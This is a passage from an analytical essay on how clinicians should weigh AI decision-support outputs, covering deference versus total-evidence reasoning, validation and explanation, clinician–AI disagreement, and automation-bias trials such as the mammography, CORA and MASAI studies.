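If she can't tell her 8 good disagreements from her 18 bad ones, she does best by always following the tool, as the track-record argument implies. But if she overrides it only when she can name information the tool didn't have, such as the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed in Henderson, she can be more accurate than the tool even though her overall record is worse. She gains from overriding as long as she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. A comparison of overall accuracy doesn't measure how well she recognises when to override.

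Lange rejects preemption for three reasons, which he thinks are especially strong for AI. First, an authority may not have considered everything a non-expert knows, and users may wrongly assume that a successful but opaque system has already considered their reasons. Second, people can get stuck with a bad authority, and AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. Third, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output gives up the basis for her belief without gaining a new one.

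He grants that preemption has some appeal, partly because machines don't get tired and operate without social or economic pressures. The second advantage is doubtful, because the people who set a model's threshold can be under those pressures. At Southside, the hypothetical heart clinic, managers lowered the threshold to earn more commission. The model's good track record in estimating risk therefore gives a doctor there no reason to defer when it recommends a test.

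Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the doctor treats the output as one more reason, possibly a very weighty one, and combines it with those she already has. The two views can give very different probabilities. Take again the clinician whose examination suggests a 10% chance of a disease that 1% of patients have, and a tool whose flag is 18 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. She multiplies the odds of disease by 18, the flag's likelihood ratio. If she adds the flag to her own evidence, the probability is about 67%, as before. If she lets the flag preempt her examination, she starts instead from the odds for patients in general, 1 to 99, and gets 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15%.

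Either answer can be correct. The 67% is right if her findings make a flag no more or less likely, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. The 15% is right if the flag already reflects everything she found, because adjusting for her findings again would count the low blood pressure twice. Most real cases probably lie between the two. Suppose the tool flags 95% of patients who have both the disease and low blood pressure, but also 50% of those who have low blood pressure without the disease. For her patient, the flag's likelihood ratio is then only 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.50), and the probability of disease is about 17%.

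Whether this matters depends on the treatment. If the threshold for treating is 10%, she should treat at any of these figures. If it is 50%, as for the fluids that might harm a dialysis patient, she should treat at 67% but not at 15% or 17%. So a total evidence view gives good results only if she knows roughly what the tool has already counted. A clinician who doesn't know this and adds the flag at full strength to her own suspicions can end up further from the truth than one who preempts.

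For practical purposes, Lange proposes a default of deferring to a system that has earned authority, with four grounds for withholding or revisiting that deference:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

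This checklist is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the view it is meant to express. A doctor who weighs all her evidence should let even a weak reason of her own shift her estimate a little, but under the checklist she either defers or doesn't, which is closer to preemption with exceptions. That may be an advantage on a busy ward, where few doctors will multiply odds. Lange also thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities, although some narrow imaging tools come close if they have had rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results.

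Pozzi and colleagues go further and argue that medicine should stop looking for an epistemic authority in these cases, whether human or artificial. An AI system's output is usually one piece of evidence that someone has to put in context and weigh against the rest, so it shouldn't have the power to make the other evidence irrelevant. They make an exception for tools whose output can stand alone, such as those that screen photographs for diabetic eye disease. The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests, because Lange is willing to call some systems authorities but denies them the power that Keren's definition would give them.

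### Does a validated model also need an explanation?

Everything so far assumes that the clinician has good reason to think the model is reliable. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) compares two views on whether she needs anything more to justify using an opaque model's output. On the Validation View, it is enough that the model has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she also needs an after-the-fact explanation that lets her understand why the model produced this output.

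Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, a theory that supports much of the Validation View. Under this theory, a clinician is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. If software that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, for example, she is justified in believing that the dose it gives is right. The evidence of reliability comes mostly from outside the algorithm. Developers can check its output against known solutions and experimental data, and test whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of how they built it. Expert judgement and the history of similar systems, including their failures, also count as evidence.

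They also doubt that explanations can do what people want from them. The usual way to explain an opaque model is to build a second, simpler program that identifies which variables drove the model's output. But the clinician then needs a reason to believe that the second program identifies them correctly, and she generally can't follow how it works either. Holm describes a more mundane problem with heat maps, which colour the regions of a scan that most influenced the output but don't show what in those regions influenced it. The clinician has to infer that herself, and she is likely to assume it was whatever she had already noticed.

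Holm still thinks explanations can be worthwhile. The ideal gas law simplifies how real gases behave but helps people understand them, and a simplified account of a neural network might do the same if researchers can bring such accounts up to a similar standard. His main argument is that when doctor and patient decide together, the patient needs reasons she can weigh. He argues that it isn't enough to tell Mary that the software recommending surgery is very accurate. When a decision doesn't need to be shared in this way, he allows that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough.

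An explanation of the model may not give Mary the reasons she needs. Even an accurate explanation, showing that the network had given weight to her postcode and two laboratory values, would not help her choose between surgery and the treatment she prefers. She needs to know how likely each treatment is to work, how certain that estimate is, and how the treatment would affect her life. Durán and Jongsma similarly say that physicians must be able to explain the implications of the treatments but don't have to explain the algorithm. In their view, the danger to a patient's autonomy comes from software that offers a single option, and they would have it rank several.

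Explanations may be more useful to the doctor. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours one treatment while a transparent model recommends another. She sees that the model gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, investigates, and learns that this ethnicity is associated with a genetic disposition to a disease she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. With an opaque model, she would have had to choose between keeping to her own judgement, knowing that it was probably worse, and acting against it without knowing what was wrong with it. Deferring would have given the patient the same treatment, but the doctor would have learned nothing that might help her with the next patient.

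Lim and colleagues claim only that this is one reason to prefer transparent models, and that greater accuracy could outweigh it. They also discuss a case from an earlier paper co-written by two of them. A patient called Hal learns that a model recommended palliative care over chemotherapy partly because he plays badminton. The explanation may be accurate, but Hal can't tell whether badminton stands in for something medically relevant or is an accident of the data. They reply that developers should design explanations to show why a factor matters, and that doctors need training in how to use them. They are warier of programs that invent a plausible justification after the fact, which they compare to a doctor hiring a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions.

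The likelihood-ratio example suggests a more modest use for transparency. The clinician with the 10% suspicion doesn't need to follow the model's whole calculation, but she does need to know whether its inputs included the blood pressure reading and whether that reading was the main reason for the flag. A developer can answer the first question with a list of inputs, even for an opaque model. Hart could have learned from such a list whether the sepsis system's inputs included dialysis. Answering the second question requires some account of how much each input contributed to the flag, and a trustworthy explanation would help most here.

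Validating or explaining a prediction doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a preterm baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups could fully accept the prediction. A doctor who is justified in believing a prediction therefore isn't yet justified in acting on it, because that also depends on what she and the patient, or here the parents, think is worth risking.

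### What validation has to show

A developer can truthfully call a model "validated" after testing it only on held-back records from the hospital that supplied its training data. A clinician at another hospital needs to know more than that before she defers to the model's predictions.

The clinician needs local validation, which means testing the model on her hospital's patients and in its workflow. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that advised on cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The hospital also has to repeat the test from time to time, since patients and practice change.

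A clinician who relies on the model's probabilities also needs evidence that they are calibrated. A hospital can check the last 200 patients to whom the model gave a risk of about 20%. About 40 of them should have had the predicted event. If only 20 did, their real risk was 10%. Suppose a treatment does more good than harm only when the risk is above 15%. A doctor who relied on the model would have treated all 200 patients, and on average the treatment would have done them more harm than good. A nurse who uses the scores only to decide whom to see first could ignore this error as long as the model ranked the patients correctly. The validation required therefore depends on which judgment the clinician leaves to the model.

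A tool can also perform well overall but poorly in the patient's group. If it is right about 95% of 900 patients and 75% of another 100, it is right about 93% overall. Poor performance is hard to detect in a small group. If the tool made no mistakes on 30 patients from one group, its true error rate in that group could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clinician whose patient belongs to a small group therefore has less reason to defer than the tool's overall accuracy suggests, even if nobody has found a problem.

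Finally, studies should show that patients do better when clinicians use the tool. The medical researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi and her colleagues, whose defence of validation Holm quotes, ask for testing across as many different populations as possible, with evidence that health outcomes improve and that marginalised groups don't bear a disproportionate share of the harm. Supporters of the Validation View compare opaque models to drugs that work for reasons nobody understands. Researchers accept such drugs because randomised trials compared patients who took them with patients who didn't. A study that checks a model's predictions against old records makes no such comparison, so if the analogy holds, accuracy studies alone don't meet the standard.

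A trial that measures patient outcomes tests the tool together with the hospital's response to it. At Nebraska Medicine, a nurse screens a high-scoring patient for infection before starting the sepsis protocol. A trial that found a benefit there would not show that patients benefit when a flag leads straight to fluids, as happened in Henderson.

### When the clinician and the tool disagree

Pozzi and colleagues test the usual advice about disagreement on a case they drafted with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, but it is small and in a minor artery. Untreated acute pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not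 always need treatment, and the standard drugs, anticoagulants, can cause serious bleeding. Clinical guidelines don't settle whether to treat a patient like this.

In a fictional case, a hospital uses a system called PE-TER to recommend treatments for pulmonary embolism. It performs about as well as human clinicians, and the hospital has used it routinely for more than five years. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants for a patient, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, favours close monitoring without drugs. The patient seems stable to her and is worried about anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

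Dr Parker could defer to PE-TER's prediction. The philosopher Thomas Grote and the neuroscientist Philipp Berens argue that deference can seem reasonable even when doctor and algorithm are about equally confident, because developers probably trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that a good record in processing data doesn't make a system an expert on this patient. Researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs against doctors, and PE-TER can't take in what Dr Parker learned by looking at and listening to the patient. She also has to answer to the patient for the decision. Pozzi and colleagues also criticise Bjerring and Busch for treating a doctor's trained eye as at most an excuse for departing from the machine's advice, when it may be a good reason to do so.

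These objections are sound, but this case is an easy test of them. PE-TER is only as good as a human clinician, so the obligation to follow a superior system never arises, and the track-record argument gives Dr Parker no reason to prefer its prediction to her own judgment. According to the paper, PE-TER also compares the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, a poor match for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. Lange's checklist also allows Dr Parker to reject its advice, since she has reasons that it plausibly didn't take into account. A harder case would be one in which PE-TER had a much better record than Dr Parker and had taken the bleeding into account, but she still felt uneasy.

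Dr Parker could instead overrule the system, as many guidelines say clinicians must be able to do. Pozzi and colleagues accept that she needs this power, but they point out that the guidelines rarely specify when she should use it. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could use it to reject good advice. To illustrate the danger, they give an example from outside medicine. In 2015, staff at the Alton Towers theme park overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system, causing a crash that seriously injured five people. They acknowledge that researchers have documented few similar cases with medical AI, which may mean that such cases are rare or that nobody has looked for them. Treating the decision as all or nothing would also hide a third option, in which PE-TER's advice might lead Dr Parker to reconsider and prescribe a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding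 than the full dose.

A third approach is to ask another doctor. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician must get a second physician's opinion whenever an AI system contradicts her initial diagnosis. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and a machine can't do as equals. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a clot in the lung may not have time for a second opinion. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment, and even if she agreed with the first doctor, both would still disagree with PE-TER.

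The earlier example of 100 patients shows roughly when a second opinion is worth the delay. The doctor and the tool disagreed about 26 patients, and the tool was right about 18 of them. A second doctor who was right in 80% of those 26 cases would diagnose about 21 correctly. That would raise the total number of correct diagnoses to about 93, compared with 90 if the first doctor followed the tool. But patients about whom a doctor and a tool disagree are probably harder than average to diagnose. If the second doctor was right about fewer than 18 of them, following the tool would have been better.

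The rule of disagreement also requires no check when the clinician and the tool agree. Pozzi and colleagues cite Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which a clinician and an AI system make the same mistake and their agreement makes the clinician more confident. In the example this happened to only 2 patients, because the errors were independent. If the tool had instead learned from doctors with the same blind spots, all 10 of its mistakes could be on patients the doctor also got wrong. They would then agree about 90 patients and be wrong about 10 of them. Training on expert opinion, which Grote and Berens offer as a reason to defer, can make an expert's agreement with the tool less reassuring.

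Pozzi and colleagues propose that clinicians first ask what kind of disagreement they have with the prediction. It may be about the evidence, because PE-TER relied mainly on the scan while Dr Parker also saw the patient. In that case she can combine both sources of evidence, repeat a test or look for more information. It may be about how much weight the evidence deserves. PE-TER's prediction might account for the earlier bleeding but give it less weight than she does, and there may be no objective standard for how much risk is acceptable. Or it may be about values. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against the bleeding.

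This is more useful than a rule that one side always wins, because each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy. A second scan can show whether there is a clot, but not how much risk of bleeding the patient should accept to treat it. The proposal is weaker on what to do when time runs out. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol and argue that some disagreements are worth sustaining because they make clinicians more careful. Dr Parker can remain unsure what to believe, but the patient will either get the drug tonight or not, and waiting is the option Dr Parker favoured from the start. The short course is justified only if she has reason to think it offers this patient the best balance of risks. Lying between the two recommendations isn't enough, because a short course may be too little if the clot is dangerous and exposes the patient to a needless risk of bleeding if it is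 harmless.

If the clinician's diagnosis of the clot matches PE-TER's and only their recommended treatments differ, Pozzi and colleagues hold that she has to tell the patient about the diagnosis, which may rest partly on the AI's output. She has a further reason to tell the patient when the difference is about values. Neither her experience nor PE-TER's five years of use can show whether this patient should fear another bleed more than the clot, and the patient has already begun to tell her their own view.

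## Do clinicians who oversee AI catch its errors?

Dr Parker had the experience to question PE-TER's advice. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, warns that clinicians who review a tool's output do not always notice when it is wrong. Hospitals often assume that they will. Researchers test this assumption by giving clinicians wrong advice about cases with known answers and counting how many follow it. Almost all of these experiments use vignettes, which are written cases, stored images or simulated patients, because misleading doctors about real patients would be unethical. The experiments can show how clinicians make mistakes, but they cannot measure how often those mistakes harm patients.

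### When the advice is wrong

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 voice consultations that 13 family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in about 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it.

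When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time. The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the other consultations, and doctors who couldn't see its wrong suggestions still made the same mistakes 39% of the time. Most of the agreement therefore wasn't deference, because some cases are hard for both doctors and machines. The remaining 17 percentage points may be automation bias, although with so few consultations the difference could be due to chance. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up, which probably makes the assistant look better by comparison.

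In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician usually kept the right answer (31 cases) but gave it up about a third of the time.

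Training in AI use doesn't seem to prevent clinicians from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the vignettes. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

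After adjustment, the planted errors lowered the physicians' scores by 14 points on average, or by about 28 points on each of the three altered vignettes if the whole loss came from those. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals suggests that it is. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice lowered their accuracy well below their unaided level.

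The best-known experiment of this type is older. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

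| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The later trials confirm that wrong advice misleads doctors, including experienced ones, but the size of the effect varies a lot. The tools in these experiments are also wrong far more often than a hospital should tolerate. The advice was wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms, and the altered advice in Pakistan was wrong 50% of the time. If doctors follow half of a tool's wrong suggestions, they will make 15 mistakes per 100 cases when the tool is wrong 30% of the time and 1 when it is wrong 2% of the time.

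A reader trial with a more accurate tool found far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists reviewed lung samples with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2%. In 12 observations, a pathologist did worse because they adopted the model's mistake.

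Clinicians can also classify a case correctly and still act on the AI's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. They classified the case wrongly but chose the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. An audit of only the trainees' image readings would have missed many of the management errors.

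### When clinicians reject correct advice

The skin-disease study shows that doctors can make errors by trusting a machine too little, although most discussion of oversight concerns doctors who trust it too much. In 171 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right. The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 61. By comparison, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 cases.

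*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which radiologists did not follow the model's correct advice in 6% to 25% of cases, depending on how the model presented it. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who had its help.

Radiologists may be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. Breast screening programmes often have two people read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either a human or an AI read each image first, and a human then read it second. When the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI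 had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms to begin with.

Outside experiments, clinicians may carry on as before when an AI system warns them. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) says that many early-warning systems for sepsis have had modest benefits largely because the warnings don't consistently change what clinicians do. Clinicians often complain that such systems flag irrelevant cases or patients they are already worried about. After many such alerts, a nurse may ignore an important one.

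### How review can add errors

A reviewer can do harm by overturning correct outputs. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of the errors, which is 20, and leaves 30. She also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds about 28 errors. The hospital pays for her to check all 1,000 cases and ends up with about 58 errors instead of 50.

The result depends heavily on how good the tool is. With the same reviewer, the numbers come out like this:

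| Tool's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 50 | 20 | about 28 | about 58 |
| 10 | 4 | about 30 | about 36 |

If e is the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and w the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns, the error rate after review is:

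e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Review reduces errors only if c / w is greater than (1 − e) / e. With a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. At an error rate of 5% the ratio must exceed 19, and at 1% it must exceed 99. The reviewer in the table has a ratio of about 13, so her review reduces errors at the 20% error rate but increases them at 5% and 1%.

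The skin-disease study seems to be an example of this. By its published counts, CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians scored 82.6% with its help, so they would have done better by copying every answer. They would have lost all 48 right answers that CORA disagreed with, but gained all 171 of its corrections.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A medical trial from the same year, by Ethan Goh and colleagues, fits this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial's 50 physicians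 scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

These results are some of the strongest evidence against requiring human review in every case, but they don't justify removing the clinician. In a vignette, someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts, so the doctor and the machine have the same information. The Henderson alert, by contrast, did not include Hart's discovery of a dialysis catheter. The experiments therefore leave out the kind of information that gives a clinician the best reason to overrule a tool.

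Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the reviewer catches only missed cancers, adds only unnecessary scans, and a missed cancer does five units of harm while an unnecessary scan does one. With the tool that makes 50 errors, she prevents 100 units of harm by catching 20 cancers and causes about 28 by adding scans. A cautious reviewer can therefore reduce total harm even if she increases the number of errors.

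### What explanations do to reliance

Early evidence on whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes was discouraging. This question is separate from whether a clinician needs an explanation to be justified in using a prediction. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians vignettes about patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right about 73% of the time unaided. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 points, and when heat maps were added to explain the predictions, accuracy was still about 9 points below the unaided level. *AI Consilium* (2026) likewise reports that the visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

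Language models can give explanations in ordinary sentences, which might be more useful than a coloured picture. Spitzer and colleagues tested this on 101 US radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 cases. A control group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4 output, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step group did best, scoring about 12 percentage points higher than the control group and 7 points higher than the group that saw little more than a diagnosis.

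The researchers conclude that the argument helped radiologists to judge whether the model was right. Their figures for how often the radiologists followed its advice support this only partly. The ranges below depend on whether the model's explanation was itself correct:

| What the radiologist saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
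| A ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A step-by-step argument | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw little more than a diagnosis. Those who saw the argument did better mainly because they accepted more of the correct advice, and because GPT-4 itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases versus 75%). In cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the argument gave no significant advantage. The researchers reasonably reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, but the result also means that a persuasive argument may not have made anyone better at spotting errors.

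The ranked list of diagnoses did worst. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. This complicates Durán and Jongsma's proposal that software rank several treatments to protect the patient's choice. Treatments differ from diagnoses, but a patient who sees five options may also assume there are no others.

Citations have a similar effect on doctors. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but only 8 times out of 23 if they thought at least one did. Supporting citations were also a good sign of accuracy, as CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. Trusting a well-supported answer is therefore sensible, though it fails badly in a minority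 of cases.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations. They told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but physicians who found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. If so, the answer caused some of the apparent effect of the citations.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would discourage asking models to give users reasons at all. They argue that a displayed chain of reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that wording like "I initially assumed" makes a program look like a careful thinker whose judgement deserves deference. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it with an experiment. The worst version of their concern didn't appear among Spitzer's radiologists, who followed no more wrong advice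 with a step-by-step argument than with little or no explanation. But those radiologists had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average and could check the reasoning against what they knew, which a junior doctor working outside her field could not do.

Explanations also do little to prevent false confirmation, in which a clinician and an AI agree on a mistake. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that this affects between 5% and 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI each are. Explanations did not meaningfully reduce it. A doctor who already agrees with the AI has little reason to read its explanation closely. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports a similar pattern among trainee radiologists. When AI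 output changed their confidence but not their reading, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

### What helps a reviewer

Asking clinicians to form their own view before they see the AI's is a popular safeguard. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this with 70 US physicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% overall, and those who wrote their own first and then revised it scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to the patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher than the group that wrote their own first.

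The researchers hadn't planted errors in the AI's advice, and seeing good advice early will help, so this result doesn't show that deciding first fails to protect doctors from bad advice. But the physicians in the skin-disease study also decided first, and a third of those who had been right still switched to the AI's wrong answer. A doctor who writes down an answer first can compare it with the AI's, but the comparison doesn't show which is correct.

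The safeguard can also fail when the AI is given the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently, but when the doctor went first, her answers were included in its input. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when she went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. If the AI has already been given the doctor's diagnoses, its agreement is poor evidence that they are right. A hospital that wants an independent check has to have the doctor and the AI each assess the case without access to the other's answers.

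Specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which case-specific warnings did help. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other.

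The traffic light may work less well in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, and another model may easily detect planted errors. Real errors often arise because a case is misleading, and several models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake. The light would then be green, and the doctor would get no warning of the error.

Reviewers also need time. Consultations with the Spanish assistant took about 11% longer, and *AI Consilium* describes a later trial in which physicians scored higher on patient-care tasks with GPT-4 but took longer to complete them. The protocol of the Pakistan trial, *Trust or Verify*, lists long shifts and diffusion of responsibility among the suspected causes of automation bias, but the trial tested neither. Its participants had more than 12 minutes per vignette, longer than many doctors get with a patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence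 of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Automation bias may therefore be greater on busy wards than in the experiments, although there is little direct evidence of how much greater.

Hospitals can give reviewers more time per case by having them check fewer cases. In the earlier example, the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If 30 of those errors are among the 100 cases where the tool is least certain, and the same reviewer checks only those 100, she catches 12 errors and adds about 2. That leaves 40 errors, compared with 58 when she checks every case. This works only if the tool tends to be less certain when it is wrong, which the hospital has to test.

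The earlier four-question test for exploitation applies to how a hospital staffs its reviews, though the trials don't discuss exploitation. A hospital might buy a tool to save on salaries, give each reviewer ten seconds per case and assure patients that a doctor checks every result. It would be profiting because patients can't see how little the check protects them. Whether it exploits them depends on whether they get worse care than it owes them. The largest trial of AI in breast screening shows that cutting human review doesn't always make care worse.

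### Results from practice

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones. In results published in 2025, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

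Finding more cancers isn't always good, since some would never have harmed the patient. For the trial's latest results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

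This trial is much better evidence than any vignette because it follows real women and includes whatever automation bias the radiologists had. It doesn't show that they caught the AI's errors, though. They may have missed some cancers because the AI gave them a low score, while finding more than enough others to make up for it. The trial also tested only one AI system in one country, and it doesn't report deaths. A hospital that used the software without the trial's rule for adding a second reader would be running an untested programme.

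Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI to replace one of the two radiologists. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the AI and the remaining radiologist detected about as many cancers with half the independent human readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements. This added arbitration is harder work, and it offset some of the work the AI saved.

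Evidence from practice about language models is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers tested whether physicians copied a chatbot's assessments. They tried to distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it, and did little better than chance. They take this as strong evidence against copying. But physicians who accepted a correct assessment might have written the same notes without it, and the comparison doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

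### Loss of skill

A reviewer who has worked with AI for years may have lost some of the skill that the doctors in these experiments had. The first prominent clinical evidence of this came from Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done without AI.

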